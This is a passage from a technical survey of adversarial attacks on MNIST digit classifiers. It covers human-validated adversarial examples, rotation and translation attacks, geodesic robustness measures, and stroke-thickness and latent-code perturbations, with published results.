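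Safe limits also vary between images of the same digit. If one 1 is upright and another already leans 25° to the right, turning both by 30° to the right leaves them at 30° and 55°. Adding one pixel of ink along every edge closes a loop 2 pixels wide but only narrows a 6-pixel loop to 4. For an image x and a transformation T with setting t, the safe settings are

S(x) = { t : O(T(x, t)) = O(x) }

A limit that is safe for a whole dataset must lie within S(x) for every image x, so the image that tolerates the least change determines it. With any wider limit, some images can be changed so much that their original label is no longer correct, and a study should report how many.

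Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, found the same problem with photographs. Brightening a dark picture helps people recognize what is in it, while brightening a bright one makes this harder. They therefore limited an estimate of the visible damage instead of the brightness setting. They set the limit for each of eight transformations through experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognize cars in transformed pictures. Their estimate suits changes that weaken local detail or add noise to it, so a limit on rotation would need its own experiment.

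### An early test with human readers

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested how well people could read the MNIST digits that their attack had altered. The attack sets selected pixels to full ink until a LeNet network outputs a chosen wrong digit. It succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

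The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Seventy-four people saw 222 unaltered images, recognized 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another 184 people saw 1,707 altered images. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, they recognized 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that level, the share named correctly fell to 71%. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, so nearly all its successes were in the more readable range.

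In a further test, 203 people saw 5,355 images in which the attack had changed pixels by varying amounts. They identified the digit correctly in 95% of all images, but in about 90% of those where the attack had added or removed the maximum amount of ink. The three groups add up to more than 349 people, so some apparently took part more than once.

People misnamed about 10% of the altered digits, but they also misnamed almost 5% of the clean ones, so the alterations added only about five percentage points of error. The averages don't show how the mistakes were distributed. If about one reader in ten misread each image, the digits were still recognizable. But if a tenth of the images had turned into other digits, the attack's reported success rate was too high. Determining which happened requires several judges per image and separate results for each image.

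### Small changes that alter the digit

Tramèr and colleagues used judges in this way to study the opposite failure. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the digit. An invariance-based adversarial example x* changes the digit but not the classifier's answer:

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and overly robust networks still answer 3.

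To make such images automatically, their program takes a test image, say an 8, and compares it with training images of all other digits. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these within the limits given above and picks the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into regions that look connected. Some regions affect which digit the image shows, such as the strokes that close the left side of an 8, while others don't, such as a slightly longer tail. The program tries every combination of regions and selects a convincing result with a generative network trained to model what each digit looks like. This selection halves the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differ from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average.

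In the simpler L∞ version, the program chooses a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, and moves every pixel towards the target's value by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced this bound.

Forty people classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its judges agreed on a new digit.

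| Type of change | Share of images that became another digit |
| --- | --- |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ with ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ with ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ with ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ with ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Changes within the usual bound of 0.3 can therefore turn at least a fifth of the digits into other digits. The automatic figures are low estimates because the program can miss such changes, and the gap between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 suggests that it often misses them.

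### How robust networks handle them

Tramèr and colleagues next tested several classifiers on the automatically altered images that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human label. Binary-ABS is a defence that converts the image to black and white and compares it with a learned model of each digit.

| Classifier | L0 changes | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
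| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD-trained, L∞ with ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, L2 with ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. The samples are small, with 21 images at ε = 0.3, so each image counts for nearly five percentage points. Some changes, including all those in the bottom row, also exceed the bound for which a network was trained. But the L∞-trained network scored 0% at ε = 0.3, which is within its training bound. The same network had 92% accuracy under attack at that bound by the usual measure, which assumes that the label never changes.

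The clearest case is a network by Zhang and colleagues, which is mathematically proven to give the stored label for at least 87% of the MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at this bound, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even when the altered image shows a different digit.

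*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an even simpler example. A classifier that always outputs 3 is perfectly robust, since no change to an image affects its answer, but it is useless for recognizing digits. The paper also shows a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people but become identical once software turns every pixel below 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Someone could exploit this on paper by drawing part of a digit in pale pencil, which a reader would see but the software would remove before the image reached the classifier.

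### The trade-off

For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that produces another digit:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Let x₂ be the nearest image to x that shows a different digit, at distance ε*(x). If the norm isn't aligned with human perception around x, some image x₁ is further away than x₂ but still shows the original digit. A network trained to give the same label to every image within some ε smaller than ε*(x) may misclassify x₁, because the training doesn't cover it. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the network wrongly gives x₂ the same label as x, so no choice of ε prevents both errors.

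For example, changing 20 pixels turns the 3 into a 5, but shifting the original 3 sideways by one pixel usually changes many more, because nearly every stroke edge moves. An L0 bound wide enough to include the shifted 3 therefore also includes the 5.

When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the bound grew. Even a network trained at ε = 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one. Protection against PGD stopped near the training bound. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% accuracy at that bound but only 7% at 0.4. The harmful invariance extended further beyond the training bound, as training at 0.2 made networks agree less with people on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

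Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few digits that are almost another digit. A network can therefore score well using features that work only on such clear digits. For example, the number of pixels with values above 0.5 helps identify an 8 in MNIST and remains informative under changes of up to 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data made networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

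Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with the network design of Mądry and colleagues. PGD training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, but agreement with people on hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79% accuracy under attack and 71% agreement, a better balance, though the trade-off remained. Rauter and colleagues also retrained an ordinary network on 500 automatically altered digits. Its clean accuracy was 95.0% when ten human judges supplied the labels, but only 7.9% when the program did.

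### Checking a reported success rate

A digit study should state the limits on its transformations and show people a random sample of the images that fooled the classifier, including some at the edge of the allowed range. The same people should also judge clean digits, since they will misread some of those too. MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, relied on visual inspection, which is easier but makes researchers the judges of their own attack.

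The judges' form needs a "not a digit" option, or they will have to guess at unreadable images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, offered this option for computer-generated digits and added an obvious image to catch inattentive workers. Judges also need enough time, because small pixel changes can fool hurried people too, as Gilmer and colleagues note. For rotations, the form should make clear which way is up.

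The rule for combining answers can change the result. Suppose five judges read a tilted digit as a 1, four as a 7 and one as no digit. The digit is still a 1 under the most-common-label rule of Fazlija and colleagues, but there is no consensus under the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues. The stricter rule is safer for measuring an attack's success rate, because a classifier that answers 7 here makes the same mistake as four of the ten judges.

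The correction itself is simple:

confirmed success rate = measured success rate × share of fooling images that kept their label

Engstrom and colleagues' attack fooled a standard MNIST network on 73.8% of the images it had classified correctly. If judges confirmed the original digit in 190 of 200 randomly chosen successful attacks, the confirmed rate would be about 70%, with a sampling error of roughly 2 points either way. This would be a lower bound on the attacker's success rate within the same limits, because the classifier may also fail at smaller angles than the ones judges reject. If judges reject a 6 turned by 30°, for example, researchers should try smaller angles, such as 20°, before counting that image as safe.

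## Rotation and translation attacks

Three numbers define how a digit is rotated and shifted: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. The attack by Engstrom and colleagues searches for values that make a classifier fail. On MNIST, the attacker may rotate a digit by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to 3 pixels along each axis, about a tenth of the image's width.

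### From three numbers to a new image

The attack rotates the image around its centre and then shifts it. With the origin at the centre, a point at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The sines and cosines form the rotation matrix, and the last terms add the shift. If the tip of a stroke is at (0, 10), 10 pixels above the centre, a 30° rotation moves it to (−5, 8.7), and a shift of 3 pixels to the right then moves it to (−2, 8.7). The rotation alone moves this tip by about 5 pixels, but it moves a point 2 pixels from the centre by only about 1 pixel. The ends of the strokes therefore move much more than the middle of the digit.

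The new positions rarely fall exactly on pixels. To fill in the new image, Engstrom and colleagues use a component by Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, who designed it so that a network could learn to straighten its own input. The component works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it undoes the shift and the rotation to find the matching position (x, y) in the original, so no pixel stays empty. It then takes a weighted average of the original pixels around that position, which is called bilinear interpolation:

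V = Σ Uₙₘ · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

Here Uₙₘ is the original pixel in row n and column m. The weight is zero for any pixel at least one step from (x, y) along either axis, so at most four pixels contribute to the new value. If the position is x = 10.3 and y = 14.6, the two pixels in column 10 have weights of 0.28 and 0.42, and the two in column 11 have weights of 0.12 and 0.18. If column 10 has full ink and column 11 has none, as at the edge of a stroke, the new pixel is 0.70.

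Interpolation also blurs the digit a little. A vertical stroke one pixel wide, shifted sideways by half a pixel, becomes two columns of half-strength ink. Where the new image extends beyond the old one, the attack fills in zeros, which match MNIST's blank background. A 3-pixel shift seldom pushes ink out of the frame, because the digits fit in a 20×20 box with a margin of about 4 pixels on each side.

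Writing T for the whole transformation, the attacker's problem is

maximize L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over |δu| ≤ 3, |δv| ≤ 3, |θ| ≤ 30°

PGD on pixels maximizes the same loss L, but over 784 numbers.

### Three ways to search

The gradient search is PGD applied to the three settings:

1. Start from a random setting within the limits.
2. Compute how the loss changes with δu, δv and θ, and take a small step in the direction that raises it.
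3. If a setting has left its permitted range, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 200 steps are complete.

Each step is a hundredth of the parameter range, so 200 full steps could cross the range twice. The attacker needs the network's weights because the gradient has to pass back through the network and then through the interpolation.

Grid search tries a fixed list:

1. Combine 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels in each case) and 31 angles (from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°). This gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings.
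2. Transform the image with each setting and submit the result.
3. Count the attack as successful if any answer is wrong.

Worst-of-10 is shorter still:

1. Draw ten random settings within the limits.
2. Submit the ten transformed images and keep the one with the highest loss.

Neither grid search nor worst-of-10 requires the model's weights. Grid search requires only the predicted class. Worst-of-10 requires the probabilities to rank the ten images, though an attacker who just wants an error can look for a wrong class instead. The settings don't depend on earlier outputs, so an attacker could prepare all ten versions of a digit before submitting the first.

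Grid search needs up to 7.75 million classifications to attack the 10,000 test images, and worst-of-10 needs 100,000. Both are feasible, but a grid search over individual pixels would not be, since even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

### Results on MNIST

The table gives the results Engstrom and colleagues published in 2019 for a convolutional network with ordinary training. The success rates cover only the 9,931 images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

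| Attack | Accuracy | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.31% | – |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 5.1% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 19.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 26.2% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 73.8% |
| Grid search, rotation only | 70.98% | 28.5% |
| Grid search, shift only | 89.80% | 9.6% |

The first three success rates could be up to 0.7 points higher, because these attacks may have turned some of the 69 original errors into correct answers.

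An accidental tilt and shift within the limits lowers the network's accuracy by only about 5 points. An attacker with ten random tries fools it on a quarter of the images, and one with 775 tries fools it on nearly three quarters. The gradient search fools the network on fewer images than ten random tries do, even though it takes 200 steps and has full access to the weights.

Rotating and shifting an image together fools the network far more often than either change alone. Rotation alone fools it on 28.5% of the images and shifts alone on 9.6%, so the two separate attacks account for at most 38.1%. At least another 35.7% of the images fail only when the attacker combines them. Software that centres each digit prevents this combination, so 28.5% is the better estimate for a system that uses it, and deskewing should reduce that figure further.

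Shifts do comparatively little harm, probably because of the network's design. Engstrom and colleagues replaced the usual fully connected layer with two more convolutional layers and global average pooling, which averages each filter's response over the whole image. The average keeps little information about where a stroke is. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling made networks much more robust to shifts but brought no improvement under a 20° rotation. *TASTE* (2026) reports that, for a different convolutional network tested on MNIST digits placed on a larger blank canvas, shifts left accuracy unchanged while rotations steadily lowered it.

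Another network did far worse within the same limits. In the 2017 workshop paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 99.17% to 63.78% under the gradient search and to 0.01%, or one test image, under grid search. The grid was finer, with 7 × 7 × 100 = 4,900 settings, but the network was also more fragile. One random transformation, which involves no grid, reduced its accuracy to 81.88%, compared with 94.23% for the later network.

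The finer grid probably explains only a small part of the difference. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used the same 775 settings as the later study and, in some experiments, compared them with a grid of 7,500, which lowered accuracy only slightly. The 26.02% figure is therefore best read as the result for one network, since another with almost the same clean accuracy can have a very different result.

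### Failures cluster in certain images

One random transformation leaves the network right 94.23% of the time. If each try were an independent draw with that probability, the share of images surviving ten tries would be

0.9423¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

The measured share is 73%. The independence assumption is wrong because some images are misclassified at many settings and others at few or none. Ten tries on a fragile image often produce several errors, but only one counts toward the success rate. If tries were independent, almost no image would be classified correctly in all 775, but 26% are.

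Perhaps there are simply two groups, with 26% of the images immune and the rest equally fragile. To produce the observed average, each fragile image would have to fail at 7.8% of settings. Ten tries would then leave

0.26 + 0.74 × 0.922¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is still well below 73%, so the vulnerable images must also differ greatly among themselves.

Engstrom and colleagues counted how many of the 775 grid settings make the network misclassify each image. For most images, only a small number do. But for about 10% of the images initially classified correctly, the network fails at a fifth or more of the settings (at least 155).

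The share of settings that cause a failure varies between images, which explains the gap between worst-of-10 and grid search. An image that fails at 20% of settings has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten random tries. The chance is about 10% for an image that fails at 1% of settings, and about 1% for an image that fails at only one of the 775. Ten tries therefore find most of the images that fail at many settings, while grid search also finds those that fail at only a few.

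The spread also helps an attacker who can write any readable 4. The attacker can test several handwritten 4s beforehand and use the most fragile one, so that even a roughly chosen tilt has a good chance of working.

### Why following the gradient fails

The gradient search starts from a random setting, which already fools the network on about 5% of images. Its 200 steps raise this to about 20%, so the gradient carries some information. But grid search finds a successful setting for 74% of images, and the gradient search misses most of these images.

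To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of randomly chosen images against the angle and the left-right shift. The plots show many low peaks, where any small step reduces the loss. MNIST digits have fewer of these peaks than photographs, but they have large flat regions where small changes in the angle or shift hardly affect the loss.

High confidence produces flat regions in the loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1. At p = 0.9999, the slope is only −0.0001. When a network classifies an upright 4 with such high confidence, the loss gradient gives the attacker almost no indication of which way to tilt it.

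A search that follows the loss uphill can also stop at a low peak. Suppose the network misreads a particular 4 only between 22° and 28°, and the loss also has a small peak at −8°, where the answer is still correct. A search that starts upright may climb the small peak and stop there. Grid search tries 22°, 24°, 26° and 28° whatever the loss is at other angles. The angles that fool a network on a real image often form several separate ranges, so testing only the extremes, −30° and 30°, would also miss failures.

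PGD on pixels has much less trouble with low peaks in the loss, and its runs from different starting points end with similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that these peaks are such an obstacle for rotation and translation attacks because there are so few dimensions to search. With 784 pixels to change, there is usually still some direction that increases the loss, but three settings offer few ways around a dip.

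Interpolation may add to the difficulty. Along one axis, the value a fraction a of the way between two pixels is (1 − a)·U₀ + a·U₁, so its slope, U₁ − U₀, depends only on those two pixels. In a blank area 2 pixels from a stroke, both pixels are zero and so is the slope, although a 3-pixel shift would bring the stroke there. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, instead estimated the slope from eight random points around each position. Gradient-based alignment of one image with another then succeeded from starting points further away. Their experiments covered alignment and classification, so they don't show how much a better slope would help an attacker.

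*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) describes VeriVis, a tool that computes and tests every distinct image a transformation can produce. Across fifteen vision systems, it found 64.8 times as many errors as existing gradient-based methods.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a search that needs only the classifier's outputs. It treats the permitted settings as a box, cuts the box into thirds and tests the centre of each part. In each round, it subdivides the parts that could still contain the worst setting, either because they are large and little explored or because their centres came close to fooling the network. It eventually divides every part, so it can't get stuck permanently at a setting that is only the worst in its neighbourhood.

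The guarantee assumes that the classifier's scores change at a rate of at most K. With n settings, getting within ε of the worst case can take on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ rounds, so the method suits a few settings but not hundreds of pixels. Wang and colleagues tested a specially trained network on rotated MNIST digits. With both GeoRobust and grid search, the measured share of digits classified correctly throughout the ±50° range was 98.2%. GeoRobust took 0.18 seconds per image.

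The problem also occurs outside classification. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, rotated the input images of a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a view of the runway. A modern gradient attack did no better than random search, while GeoRobust found the most failures at every rotation limit they tried.

### The smallest change that fools a classifier

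Engstrom and colleagues set limits on rotation and translation and measure how often a classifier fails within them. Manitest, an earlier method by Fawzi and Frossard, instead measures how far a digit must be transformed, without fixed limits, before the classifier's prediction changes. This is difficult because an angle, a shift and a change of size must be expressed as a single distance.

The L2 norm is a poor choice for measuring how far a stroke has moved. For example, shifting a one-pixel stroke at the second of five positions, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), by one pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and shifting it by three gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Both results are at an L2 distance of 1.41 from the original, because once two strokes no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the L2 distance between the images.

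Manitest instead adds up the small L2 changes along the way. Each pixel of movement contributes 1.41, so the first shift has a length of 1.41 and the second a length of 4.24. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest such path a geodesic distance. For a path γ that starts at the original image and ends at the transformed one, the length is

L(γ) = ∫ ‖dI_γ(t)/dt‖ dt

where I_γ(t) is the image at point t of the path and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The score of an image is the length of the shortest path to any transformation that changes the classifier's answer, divided by the L2 norm of the image itself. The score of a classifier is the average over many images, and a higher score means that the classifier tolerates more change.

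To find the shortest path, Manitest places a grid over the settings, with steps of half a pixel for translation, 9° for rotation and a tenth for size. It starts at the unchanged image and works outwards in order of distance, running the classifier at each grid point and stopping at the first one where the answer changes. This finds the smallest transformation on the grid that fools the classifier, apart from small errors in the distances. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of settings.

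In 2015 Fawzi and Frossard compared four MNIST classifiers. Two were support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, one with straight boundaries and one with curved ones. The third was a small convolutional network, and the fourth used a scattering transform, a set of fixed filters designed to tolerate small deformations.

| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Rotation and resizing | All three |
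| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, straight boundaries | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundaries | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering transform | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Shift scores can be roughly converted to pixels, which are easier to picture. Moving a solid vertical stroke w pixels wide sideways by one pixel adds √(2/w) to the score. For strokes 2 or 3 pixels wide, the convolutional network's score of 1.7 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 2 pixels, which is within the 3-pixel limit of the later attack.

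The last two classifiers have nearly the same test error, but the scattering transform tolerates shifts better and the convolutional network does slightly better on rotation and resizing. Clean accuracy isn't enough to tell which classifier is harder to fool, and the two networks of Engstrom and colleagues also show this.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the outward search with gradient steps. Their method, ManiFool, repeats the following until the classifier changes its answer:

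1. Compute the pixel changes that would most quickly close the gap between the score of the current class and that of another class.
2. Find the combination of small shifts, rotations and resizings that comes closest to those pixel changes.
3. Apply that transformation to the image.

Step 2 is a projection that gives the new direction u = −J⁺∇g. Here g is the gap between the two scores, each column of the matrix J describes how the pixels change when one setting changes slightly, and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. ManiFool runs once for each rival class and returns the smallest successful transformation. It chooses the length of each step by trial and carries over some momentum from the previous one, which makes it less likely to stop at a poor local optimum.

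Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST training images. Both methods search for the smallest change, so a lower score is better.

| Allowed changes | ManiFool: score | ManiFool: time | Manitest: score | Manitest: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and resizing | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
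| All three | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were between 1% and 9% larger on average, and it was up to ten times as fast. This seems to conflict with the poor results of the gradient search, and Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a gradient method could come close to the true minimum on such an uneven surface. An average can hide individual images on which ManiFool's transformations were far too large. ManiFool also has an easier task, because it makes a separate attempt for each rival class and has no limit on the size of the transformation, whereas the gradient search has to succeed within 30° and 3 pixels. A transformation that is 9% too large barely affects an average distance, but it can exceed a fixed limit and make the attack fail.

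### What the 30-degree limit assumes

A 30° tilt equals the angle between 12 and 1 on a clock face. Counting every error within the limit as a successful attack assumes that people would read every digit correctly at all 775 settings. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this assumption on people.

The assumption is safe for shifts, since moving a digit by 3 pixels leaves its shape intact apart from slight blurring. The 9.6% success rate for shifts alone therefore holds regardless of how people read tilted digits. There is also some evidence that the assumption holds for rotation. The network that Wang and colleagues tested on rotations of up to ±50° classified 98.2% of the digits correctly, which would be unlikely if tilting regularly made one digit look like another. However, the network had learned from tilted digits with their original labels, and it may rely on details that a person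 would overlook.

The search also makes unreadable images more common among successful attacks. Suppose people would misread 1% of all combinations of image and setting. The network fails on about 6% of them. If the network also fails on every combination that people misread, about a sixth of its failures no longer show the original digit clearly. Showing people randomly tilted digits would measure only the 1% rate.

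One remedy is to use Manitest's idea and keep the mildest setting that fools the network on each image, instead of any setting that works. This is certain to reduce an extreme tilt for the most fragile images. Only 150 of the 775 settings tilt the digit by more than 24°, so if 155 or more settings fool the network on an image, at least one of them must tilt the digit by 24° or less.

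## Stroke thickness, bent strokes and generated digits

Rotating or shifting a digit leaves its shape intact, but writers also vary the shape by using a thicker pen, bending a stroke or forming the digit in an unusual way. One number can describe thickness, but no short formula covers every way to write a 7. Some attacks therefore use networks trained on MNIST to model how handwriting varies.

### Thinner and thicker strokes

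Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, wrote a program that measures and changes the stroke width of MNIST digits. They wanted to test what networks learn about shape, and did not design it as an attack. It works in seven steps:

1. Enlarge the image from 28×28 to 112×112 pixels, because width measurements at the original size would be too coarse.
2. Turn every pixel above half the intensity range into ink and every other pixel into background.
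3. For each ink pixel, compute the distance to the nearest edge of the stroke.
4. Find the skeleton, the line of points equally far from two or more edge points.
5. Estimate the stroke width w as twice the average distance along the skeleton.
6. Erode or dilate the strokes with a disc whose radius is proportional to w.
7. Shrink the result back to 28×28 pixels.

Erosion keeps an ink pixel only if the whole disc around it lies within the ink. Dilation adds ink wherever the disc around a pixel touches a stroke. In a single row of pixels, with a disc that reaches one pixel to each side, a stroke three pixels wide changes like this:

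| | Pixels |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Eroded | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Dilated | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

Castro and colleagues chose the discs so that strokes become about 70% thinner or 100% thicker. Each side of a stroke moves by the disc's radius, so a stroke of width w needs a radius of 0.35w for thinning and 0.5w for thickening. For example, a stroke 3 pixels wide is 12 pixels wide in the enlarged image. Erosion with a radius of 4.2 pixels reduces it to 3.6 pixels, or 0.9 in the final image. Dilation with a radius of 6 pixels widens it to 24 pixels, or 6 in the final image.

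By the same arithmetic, thinning deletes any part of a stroke narrower than 0.7w, and thickening fills any gap up to w wide. A digit written with uneven pressure can therefore lose its thin connecting lines, and the loop of a 6 fills in if it is no wider than the stroke. Castro and colleagues considered most of the altered digits very plausible, but they did not ask other people to read them.

Anyone can produce these widths with a pen. In a digit 10 mm tall, strokes of 0.9, 3 and 6 pixels are 0.45, 1.5 and 3 mm wide, roughly the widths of a fine ballpoint, a felt-tip and a marker. The program slightly exaggerates the effect of a marker because dilation also lengthens the strokes. When dilation thickens the strokes of a 20-pixel digit from 3 pixels to 6, the digit grows to 23 pixels. Software that fits it back into the standard box would reduce the stroke width to 5.2 pixels.

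It is less clear how often a change of thickness fools a classifier. Castro and colleagues report no accuracy for thinned or thickened digits, either on average or for the worst width. No one seems to have published a worst-case figure for thickness comparable to the 26.02% that Engstrom and colleagues measured for rotations and shifts.

Castro and colleagues measured accuracy under two kinds of local damage. Swelling thickens the stroke around a random point on the skeleton, as an ink blot would. A pixel at distance d from that point receives the value at distance d·(d/R)⁶, where R = 1.5√w and w is the stroke width in pixels. For a stroke 4 pixels wide, R is 3, so a background pixel 2.5 pixels from the point receives the value 0.84 pixels from it, which is ink. Fracturing cuts three 1.5-pixel gaps into the strokes, away from their ends and junctions.

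The researchers trained four classifiers on plain digits and tested them on a mixture of plain, swollen and fractured ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy on plain digits | Accuracy on the mixture | Drop on damaged digits alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.25% | 95.22% | 1.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 95.71% | 92.47% | 4.9 points |
| Fully connected network | 97.97% | 93.15% | 7.2 points |
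| LeNet-5 | 98.95% | 95.33% | 5.4 points |

The nearest-neighbour method lost little accuracy, perhaps because it compares whole images and local damage changes only a few pixels. The table shows average effects, since the program damaged each image at random and did not search for the worst place. Searching for the worst rotation and shift lowered accuracy far more than picking one at random. An attacker who tried many positions for a blot or a gap, both easy to make with a pen, might also do much more harm than the table shows.

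A thickness attack could use the same kind of search. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, extended the program to set a chosen stroke width instead of changing the existing one by a percentage. An attacker could then test ten or twenty stroke widths on every digit.

The result would depend heavily on the training data. MNIST contains a wide range of stroke widths, which should protect a classifier within that range. The training set in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) was deliberately built without this protection, with thin strokes for the digits 0 to 4 and thick strokes for 5 to 9, while thickness varies at random in the test set. A network trained on such images can rely partly on thickness to tell the classes apart, so a 3 written with a marker might fool it.

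### Changing one number in a learned code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, a different group from the developers of GeoRobust, let a network discover the settings. Their encoder compresses a digit into 20 numbers, z₁ to z₂₀, and a decoder turns the numbers back into an image. The attack adds an amount Δ to one of them:

x* = D(z₁, …, zᵢ + Δ, …, z₂₀)

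Training has four aims: the decoded image should resemble the original, each number should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, the numbers should vary independently, and a separate classifier should be unable to tell the digit's class from them. If this works, each number controls one property of the handwriting without changing the digit's class. Wang and colleagues inspected the decoded images and identified numbers that control thickness, rotation, horizontal scale and the bend in a horizontal stroke.

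However, these aims conflict. The decoder can redraw a 7 as a 7 only if the code keeps some information about the class, so changing one of the code's numbers may change the digit as well as its style.

The search needs only the classifier's answers:

1. Draw a batch of random values for Δ from a narrow range near zero.
2. Decode the changed codes and submit the images to the classifier.
3. Compute the effective ratio, the share of the batch that changes the classifier's answer.
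4. If the ratio or the images' similarity to the original is too low, move to a range further from zero and repeat.
5. Otherwise, keep the smallest Δ that worked.

By default, the effective ratio must be at least 10% and the structural similarity at least 52%. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas of two images, and identical images score 100%.

Wang and colleagues attacked a LeNet network with 99.1% accuracy on clean MNIST images. At the 10% hurdle, changing one particular number in the code succeeded on more than 80% of the digits, and the rate reached 100% when the attacker could choose which number to change. Random changes to the whole code succeeded on 0% at the same hurdle. In one example, changing the thickness of a 7 made the classifier label it a 1.

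The effective ratio is a useful measure for handwriting because nobody can set a pen's thickness or slant exactly. A change that works over a range of values is more practical than one that works at only one. The 10% threshold is low, though, since a change can meet it even if nine out of ten values in the range fail. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold above about 50%, the success rate fell towards zero.

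The success rates are also hard to interpret because the experiments included no human judges. If people also read the thickened 7 as a 1, the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of one demonstration as fooling both a classifier and a person. The altered digits had an average structural similarity of about 82%, or 84% with a better decoder, but the 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that the digit is the same.

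Two details of the method could raise the measured success rate further. The researchers tried values of Δ from −10 to 10, although a number in the code has a standard deviation of about 1, so the larger changes go far beyond the handwriting in MNIST. The effective ratio also compares the classifier's answer on the decoded image with its answer on the original, so an error caused by poor decoding rather than the change in thickness counts as a success. Classifying the image decoded from each unchanged code would separate the two causes.

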